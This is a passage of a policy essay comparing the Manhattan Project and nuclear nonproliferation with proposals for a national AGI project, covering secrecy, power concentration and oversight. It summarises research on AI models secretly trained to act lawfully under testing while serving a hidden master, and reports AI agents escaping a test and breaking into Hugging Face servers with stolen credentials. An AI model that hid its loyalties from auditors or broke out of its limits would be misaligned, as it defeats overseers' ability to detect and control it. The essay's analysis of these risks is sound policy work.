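Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1942, when the U.S. Army had spent only about $16 million on its own bomb project, Germany had decided that such a project was unlikely to succeed. The Allies did not know this until an intelligence mission entered liberated Europe. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the mission's leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

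The work continued, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left on grounds of conscience in late 1944. According to the museum, he was the only scientist to do so. According to CERN Courier, it is remarkable that so few of the others questioned whether to go on, since they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

By then the project had other purposes. In April 1945 Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help end the war sooner and save American lives. He added that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of preserving world peace would greatly increase. Supporters of a democratic lead in AI make much the same argument.

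On 1 June an advisory group under Stimson, the Interim Committee, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, a group of scientists in Chicago objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued for demonstrating the bomb first instead of dropping it on an inhabited city. They warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years and that a surprise attack would set off an unlimited arms race unless an international agreement followed at once. If a race was unavoidable, they wanted to delay it as long as possible so that the United States could extend its head start. Stimson and his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, were not persuaded, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011).

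Leo Szilard, a member of the Franck group, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The petition went through the physicist Arthur Compton and Groves's deputy to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson was away when it reached his office, so his assistant filed it as secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

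Groves disliked Szilard and was already looking for grounds to act against him. In a letter (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), he asked Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard. The scientists who objected had sent their case in writing through the proper channels, which Groves controlled.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Some advice from scientists did influence officials. In the *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Oppenheimer and three other physicists accepted military use of the bomb but wanted the United States to tell Russia, France and China about it first. The Interim Committee partly agreed. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, though Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

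Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He and Theodore Hall, an American whom the laboratory had hired at 18, independently gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the bomb in August 1949, although Groves had thought the American monopoly might last as long as 20 years.

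The Manhattan Project's security chiefly targeted Germany, as Wellerstein points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). It kept the project secret from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies probably saved their country's scientists a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors and plants, which took perhaps 600,000 workers. A thief who copied a trained AI model could skip the equivalent of that stage.

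### The Quebec Agreement and the break with Britain

Britain did important early research on the bomb but could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival. It reluctantly accepted American leadership, according to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010). Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms on 19 August 1943 in the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943). It begins with promises that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent.

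The remaining terms were less equal. Churchill let the American president decide what Britain would get from any postwar commercial uses, because the United States was paying for most of the production. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian in Washington would divide up work and scarce materials. Scientists in the same field could exchange ideas freely, but the committee had to approve any sharing of information about the design and running of large plants. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to knowledge about the plants, on which the project had spent most of its money.

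In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat unless they jointly ended it. Roosevelt died the following April. According to the US State Department, the responsible American officials then had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

The new administration was less willing to cooperate with Britain. Minutes from late 1945 in the State Department archives show Patterson insisting that a new document would completely replace the Quebec Agreement. Truman signed another promise of cooperation that November, but in April 1946 he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build its own plants.

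Congress completed the break by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also created a category of "restricted data" that officials could not share with any foreign country, including Britain. Most legislators who voted for the act had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, they demanded that it end. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited exchanges of information.

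British ministers had by then secretly decided to build their own bomb, which they tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also make a hydrogen bomb. The case is discouraging for a coalition of democracies because Britain had supplied scientists and ideas to its closest ally in wartime, and a promise between the two leaders still did not bind a legislature that had not seen it. The British government published the text only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record.

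### A plan for international ownership

A few months before the act passed, American officials proposed giving up the national monopoly. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had asked a panel under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The panel's Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 recommended an international authority that would own uranium mines and every plant that could make material for weapons, while countries could run safer reactors themselves.

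The panel thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for civilian reactors can also make material for bombs. If the authority were the only legal owner of such plants, finding one owned by a country would be enough to show that the country was cheating.

Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. By the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed.

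Lilienthal became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Scott names him among the leading high modernists but does not explain why. The atomic plan was high modernist in some ways, since a handful of experts designed an entire world industry in about two months. But it needed other governments' consent, and it lapsed when the Soviet Union refused.

### The offer of peaceful atoms

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower made a proposal that was much easier to accept. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Congress relaxed the 1946 act the following year. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it never became the bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. Instead, the United States supplied research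 reactors, fuel and training directly to dozens of countries, which promised to use them for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the exchange more formal. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help are supposed to. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but that promise has held up poorly. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more weapons.

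Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all of them built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have the bomb and states that could not. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

India also showed how peaceful nuclear aid could help a weapons programme. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit inspectors. American institutions trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists. India built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium.

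India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. The claim had some basis, because the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, and the treaty offers members the benefits of such explosions. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on tighter rules, and their group later required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, giving it access to civilian nuclear trade even though it had refused to join the treaty and had built an arsenal.

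### Where AI differs

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misleading AI policy. She finds them helpful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But those executives run private businesses that release their models to the public, and the harm would come later, when other people used the models to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Drawing on two other specialists, she argues that nothing about nuclear weapons corresponds to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

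The most extreme case is a model whose developer publishes the weights. A state needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver a nuclear warhead, and export rules can restrict the supply of missiles. Little can stop the spread of a published model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some additional training.

AI's wide range of civilian uses creates a different problem for anyone copying Atoms for Peace. To make a bomb, India had to extract plutonium from used fuel, a separate industrial step that inspectors can look for. An AI model that helps design medicines may also be able to help design pathogens without any such step. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this generality is reason enough to reject the nuclear model for AI policy.

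AI's risks are also harder to specify than those of nuclear weapons. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that everyone knows a nuclear weapon would be catastrophic, while AI's dangers are uncertain and keep changing. Groves knew what he had to build and could test in one morning whether it worked. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, let alone for whether it is under control.

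In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks the nuclear comparison is popular partly because it is comforting, since people remember the arms race as a danger that governments managed and the West survived. He thinks the main difference is economic, because AI has grown out of private fortunes and heavy borrowing. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

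Aschenbrenner could accept most of this and reply that it describes the arrangement he wants to replace. A national project could stop the release of dangerous models, but it would then have to withdraw or restrict products that people and businesses already relied on, with investors' money at stake. Groves never faced that problem, so the Manhattan Project doesn't show how to solve it.

### The case for the precedents

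Supporters point out that the Manhattan Project worked. Groves took charge in September 1942, before anyone had produced a nuclear chain reaction, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Universities, large companies and the Army built several competing kinds of plant at once because they could not wait to learn which would succeed. People who want a second Manhattan Project for AI, the subject of CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, have this pooling of public and private talent in mind.

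They can also point to what happened afterwards. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes at various stages. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds it plausible that the bomb made another world war less likely, because nuclear powers could not fight each other directly without risking their own destruction.

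This is strong evidence that an imperfect bargain can be useful. India's test did not lead to the general collapse many had predicted, and exporters responded by tightening their rules. But it is hard to say how much the offer of civilian technology contributed. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American military protection, which they risked losing along with the reactors, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

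The physical difficulty of making a bomb helped too. Enriched uranium and plutonium come from large plants that take years to build, so governments had time to notice a weapons programme and inspectors had something to count. Monitoring advanced chips might do the same for the training of the largest AI models, but not for copies of a model that has already leaked.

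## Who would command a national project

The Manhattan Project had a clear chain of command. Groves answered to Stimson, and Stimson answered to the president. Aschenbrenner wants a similar chain of command for superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. He argues that only constitutional government has ever kept power of that kind under control for long.

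### The case for constitutional government

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that the American armed forces could already take over the country or kill almost every civilian in it. Laws, courts and long-standing norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, prevent this. Nobody tries to balance the government's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies their own. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones.

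AI companies' own safeguards have a much shorter history. Aschenbrenner says their special governance structures collapsed at the first test. He apparently means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Aschenbrenner therefore regards private control as the radical proposal, a bet that chief executives with military power would become benevolent dictators. He thinks one of them could quite plausibly overthrow the US government. He also thinks labs monitor their staff so poorly that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

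This worry about companies has continued since the 2024 debate. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to eventually rely on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and thinks the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. But she notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, which for now limits what any one of them could do alone. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public ownership on the ground that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and says such calls recur in technological revolutions, with the same argument for central management each time.

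Aschenbrenner is right that constitutional government has a far better record than any company's board, but governments earned that record while they depended on people to carry out their orders. He explains in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have taken over most of their work. A president with an automated army would not need the generals either, whose refusal to obey illegal orders is one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on.

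### An advantage over the rest of the country

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply a domestic threat. A small group would control the superintelligence, whether that was a company, the head of a project or part of the national security establishment. If superintelligence would let the United States defeat China despite China's nuclear weapons, it would give that group the same decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and the survival of American democracy would depend on the group's goodwill and competence.

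Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any institution could limit a power this great. If none could, the best available outcome would be enlightened despotism, not the democracy that supporters of the race say they are defending. Even if superintelligence and democracy are compatible in principle, a race would force the developers to work fast, in secret and without public input, which Katzke and Futerman think would undermine the country's claim to act on democracy's behalf.

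This argument applies most clearly to plans that promise a decisive advantage. It is weaker against a plan that aims for a lead of only a year or two, which might not be enough to overcome either a rival's nuclear deterrent or the country's other institutions. A weapon that can defeat a country is also not enough to rule one. In August 1945 nobody could answer the American atomic bomb, but Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, could not have used it to take over Washington, because a bomb cannot arrest opponents or collect taxes. Superintelligence would give its controllers power at home only if it could also do the work of the people whose help they would otherwise need.

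### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run government departments and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, they can stop the attempt. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

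Power could begin to concentrate in one leader through ordinary automation. A government might replace some of its analysts, administrators and soldiers with AI because it is cheaper or faster, or because a rival country is doing the same. Each replacement removes someone who could have refused an order, leaked a document or resigned. If the new systems obey the head of the institution rather than the law, that person gains a workforce that will carry out any instruction. An elected leader with such a workforce might not need a sudden coup to take control, because they could ignore the courts and harass opponents until elections no longer mattered.

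A secret loyalty would be much harder for officials to discover than a system's open obedience to one person. Someone with access to the training process, perhaps an executive or a foreign agent, could train a model to behave lawfully in tests while serving a hidden master. Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviours that survived standard safety training. Since labs increasingly use their models to build the next ones, a model with a secret loyalty might pass it on to its successors. The armed forces could adopt those successors without knowing whom they served, and the conspirators could wait to act until enough of the military depended on the models.

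A small group could also gain power by keeping the most capable systems to itself. Once AI can do most AI research, the models inside a lab may improve much faster than those it sells. A few people could then set a vast number of copies of these internal models to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. Today a frontier lab needs hundreds of researchers, and some of them would probably notice such a scheme and object. An automated lab would have far fewer people who could object. Its leaders could also use their best model to hide secret loyalties in AI systems from auditors who had only weaker models.

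The physical part of such a takeover would probably be the slowest, because human soldiers still control most weapons and armies take years to buy and deploy new equipment. But a group that could hack, persuade and plan far better than its opponents might not need many robots, especially if it already held high office. The account is a warning about a possible route to power, and nobody has yet seized a state this way.

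Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that models refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. These recommendations apply to private labs as well as governments. But a national project that puts the best researchers, chips and models under one command makes it harder to share access or find independent experts to check the models.

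### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, concentration of power and security.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could slow that race without a merger, and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition can also make AI safer, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

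A single national project could either increase or reduce America's lead over China. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips would save about a year, which suggests a bigger lead and more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. However, a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to use its lead for a pause.

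Forethought expects a single project to concentrate power more than several projects would. It would have no Western competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five. The project could license companies to adapt and sell its models, which would widen access. But officials could withdraw those licences, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

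Whether a single project would be more secure is also uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. A large enough project could also have as many buildings and employees to protect as several smaller ones. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal a well-guarded model and would have a stronger reason to try. The government could instead require every lab to meet a high security standard, but a thief needs only one copy and would look for the lab with the worst security.

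Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralization would be good or bad. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They are much more confident that nobody should be very sure it would be good. They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the government designs and regulates the result well.

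Hadshar and Davidson's best guess depends partly on how dangerous they think AI itself is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and believed one project would be more careful, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. They also say they could be wrong about whether several labs can be secure enough, and about whether regulation could restrain a race between them.

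Forethought also argues that development won't inevitably end up in one project. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies will be able to afford it. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Regulators could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

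### Boards, audits and the Senate

Aschenbrenner proposes few safeguards. Besides congressional oversight, he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, so that legislators know more about it than they did about the Manhattan Project. He also hopes democratic allies would act as a check. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a more detailed design but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a much larger model or using a new one internally. Before each major step, the researchers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

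Appointments to the board would follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The nuclear safety board can only make recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, as a precedent for binding decisions.

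The design also separates jobs that would create a conflict of interest if combined. An audit team would check whether the project followed its own safety rules, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Another team would estimate the risk of catastrophe but would not manage it, so that wanting the project to continue would not bias the estimates. A separate intelligence office would track China's progress, because the people building AGI might exaggerate it to justify going faster. The president could order an immediate halt to training. Technical staff could too, but they would need approval from more senior people for longer pauses.

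These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than a seizure of power, and Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power is beyond the scope of the proposal. As far as possible, the board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others. It could therefore block a model that its developers might lose control of, but would have little say if a president used a controllable one against political opponents. The design does call for a plan to respond if a group inside the project attempts a coup, possibly through an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would be much less reliable if the armed forces already depended on the project's AI.

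A determined president could also put pressure on the board. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. Senate confirmation gives legislators a say in who joins such a board, but it does not guarantee that members can keep their seats after refusing the president something.

Forethought suggests limiting what the project does instead of relying only on people to supervise it. The project would run the first and most expensive stage of training and test the results for safety. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them, so that technical knowledge and capable AI also exist outside the government. But Hadshar and Davidson have not found a plan that they think comes close to solving the problem, because a project with enough power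 could ignore its limits.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it could also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to disobey such orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly proposes that fully autonomous weapons and the systems that coordinate them should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight.

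Such rules would be most valuable, and hardest to apply, in a constitutional crisis. If a president and a court gave conflicting orders, a model would have to decide which of them had legitimate authority. A conspirator could also train a model to obey one person with much the same methods that developers would use to train it to obey the constitution. Outsiders would need to inspect both the rules and the training, but the people running a secretive project would want to keep most of them away.

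The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which gives some idea of how a government might react to a model that can refuse orders. The department did not want a contractor to decide which lawful operations could go ahead, a position that has a basis in Aschenbrenner's own principle that an elected government should command the military. But mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would also be among the most useful tools for someone seizing power at home. Congress could answer the objection to private control by writing the limits into law, so that no company had to impose them by contract.

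### Amodei's distrust of governments and companies

By June 2026 Amodei worried that AI would soon be too capable to "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He was concerned that AI could suddenly give governments new powers that existing democratic oversight would not catch. A drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. A surveillance system could combine widely available information to work out the most private details of every citizen's life. As examples of the danger from companies, he cited the East India Company, which acquired some of the powers of a state, and the businesses that captured parts of government in America's Gilded Age.

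Amodei wants checks on both AI companies and the state. He thinks AI companies should divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do, and gives as one example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for analysis. He would also give anyone facing regulatory or legal action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would lose its independence if nationalized, so he has an interest in this division of power between companies and the state, though his reasons for distrusting companies also apply to Anthropic.

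If Amodei is right, a national project should not merge every lab under one government, because separate companies are among the few organizations outside the state able to recognize and expose a misuse of AI. The allied countries in Aschenbrenner's plan would be a weaker check. Britain, for example, lost its veto over American use of the atomic bomb. But separate companies would keep racing unless the government regulated them, and one of them might become too powerful itself.

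Amodei's coalition would need the AI-powered drones and intelligence systems that he fears a government could turn on its citizens. He would require members to adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not explain what the others could do if the strongest member abandoned its safeguards. Smaller members could threaten to leave, but they might then lose access to American chips and protection. The United States itself would not yet meet the standard, because according to Amodei's essay its law still allows the government to buy and analyse personal data.

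## The place left for citizens, scientists and employees

Boards and auditors can restrain a national project or a coalition only if somebody notices that something is wrong and is free to report it. Scott's fourth condition for disaster was a civil society too weak to resist, so it matters how much room each plan leaves for researchers, reporters and voters to object.

### Working conditions on a secure site

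*Lock down the labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, gives more detail on Aschenbrenner's demands for vetting, monitoring and classified workrooms. Researchers would take regular integrity tests. Each would know only the research their job required, and several people might have to approve running any code. The classified workrooms, known as SCIFs, tend to have thick concrete walls and are sometimes underground, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison.

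The list also includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but Aschenbrenner does not explain whether he means leaving the site, the job or the country. A limit on resigning would be the most serious, because it would remove the simplest way for an employee to object, which Joseph Rotblat used when he left Los Alamos in 1944.

Aschenbrenner says thousands of lab employees had access to the most important secrets in 2024, though probably only dozens at a given lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. The project could isolate and monitor those few. He accepts that security would slow research. He argues that a lab that became 10% slower on its own would lose ground to competitors, but if every lab accepted the delay, the country would keep a lead it would otherwise lose to theft.

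The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the loss from strict separation could be much larger. Oppenheimer thought so at Los Alamos, where he persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss each other's work.

Researchers may face many of these rules even without a national project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit project in which more than 50 people, including lab decision-makers, data-centre operators and national security leaders, are working out how to protect frontier AI from hostile states. MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, has put online a draft standard that bases its rules for buildings on those for SCIFs. But a researcher who found the conditions at a private lab unbearable could still resign.

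### Publication, courts and the press

Aschenbrenner defends secrecy with the example of Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 measured graphite and found that it might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Niels Bohr had insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and Fermi lost his temper at Szilard's request, but he eventually kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check his own against. The German project chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. If Wellerstein is right that Germany failed because it never built the necessary industry, secrecy deserves less of the credit. Fermi also made the decision himself, after a colleague persuaded him, whereas a security officer would make it for him in a national project.

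The leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, so a national project would reduce published research only slightly further. Outsiders would lose more if the project stopped selling its models, because they could no longer test them.

Secrecy would also make it harder to sue, because a court needs a plaintiff who knows what happened. In October 2025 three large unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that the government was using AI to search social media for opinions it disliked. According to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, agencies were scanning the posts of visa holders and permanent residents and using what they found as grounds for deportation. The unions could bring that case because the programme was public knowledge. But in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge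 to secret foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them.

Reporters could face direct censorship. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Congress could pass a comparable law for AI research. Aschenbrenner wants legislators to know about the project, but he does not discuss what the press could print.

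He thinks publishing the best models would give superintelligence to China and make new weapons available to terrorists. He would still let developers publish models a couple of years behind the frontier, so that the benefits spread. That delay now looks long, because Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that by August 2026 free models, including Chinese ones, were only a few months behind the leading labs. If American developers had to wait two years, people who wanted an open model would probably use a Chinese one.

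The government might be able to stop independent research without banning it. The president could use the Defense Production Act to give a national project first claim on advanced chips, leaving everyone else without enough computing power to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible "de-facto ban". Experts disagree about how likely it is, and the move might need approval from Congress or the courts.

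### A civilian market after the danger

In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, companies would return to ordinary business only "once the initial peril has passed". Even then, the government would keep the military uses for itself and enforce safety rules.

He does not say when this would happen, how to tell that the danger is over, or who would decide. The threats he lists, which include terrorists, rogue states and other countries' superintelligence projects, may never go away. Even with nuclear power, Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954, nine years after Hiroshima, or the fuel until 1964. Until the market opened, most people would have no part in Aschenbrenner's plan beyond electing the government that ran it.

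### Amodei's civil-liberties proposals

Amodei expects more of the public. In his June 2026 essay, he calls public concern about AI "democratic accountability working as it should" and rejects the view, popular in his industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. His proposed limits on autonomous weapons and bulk data purchases would protect citizens from a government that uses AI against them. The weapons ban would apply only at home, because he thinks a democracy may need such weapons against a foreign invader, as Ukraine might against Russia. The legal gap that allows the data purchases is older than AI, but he wants to close it now because AI makes personal data far more revealing.

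His most unusual idea is that people in a legal dispute with the government should have a right to AI as capable as the government's. He suggests basing this right on the law of administrative procedure, on due process or on the constitutional right to a lawyer. This could be fairly simple in a tax dispute, but an agency that wanted to use a classified model would have to give the other side access or not use the model.

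The strength of these protections would depend on the country. For the United States, Amodei offers them as "policy ideas we should consider". Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial money for both, but it published nothing similar on civil liberties. Similar safeguards are a condition of membership in the coalition, however, so Amodei demands more of countries that want to join than of his own government. The coalition would also share intelligence and maintain classified computing power, so some of its work would be as hard for citizens to examine as a national project.

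New laws could make a difference because there are few existing ones. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, points out that no federal statute covers autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. A contract that allows "all lawful use" therefore allows almost any use in those two areas.

### Letters, resignations and dismissals

Employees of AI companies objected publicly several times in 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

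More than a thousand tech workers signed another letter, quoted in *the left should start taking ai capabilities seriously*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These workers wanted the state to intervene to slow that development.

Other employees left. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who remained at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

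The most disputed case began when a group of AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed the break-in in July and brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

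ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

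OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule. The case does show that a private lab can punish its staff severely without help from the state. But the researchers could still publish their complaint, and reporters could ask the company about it. On Aschenbrenner's secure site, an unauthorized conversation with METR could be a crime, and the letter might be one too.

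### What Americans told pollsters

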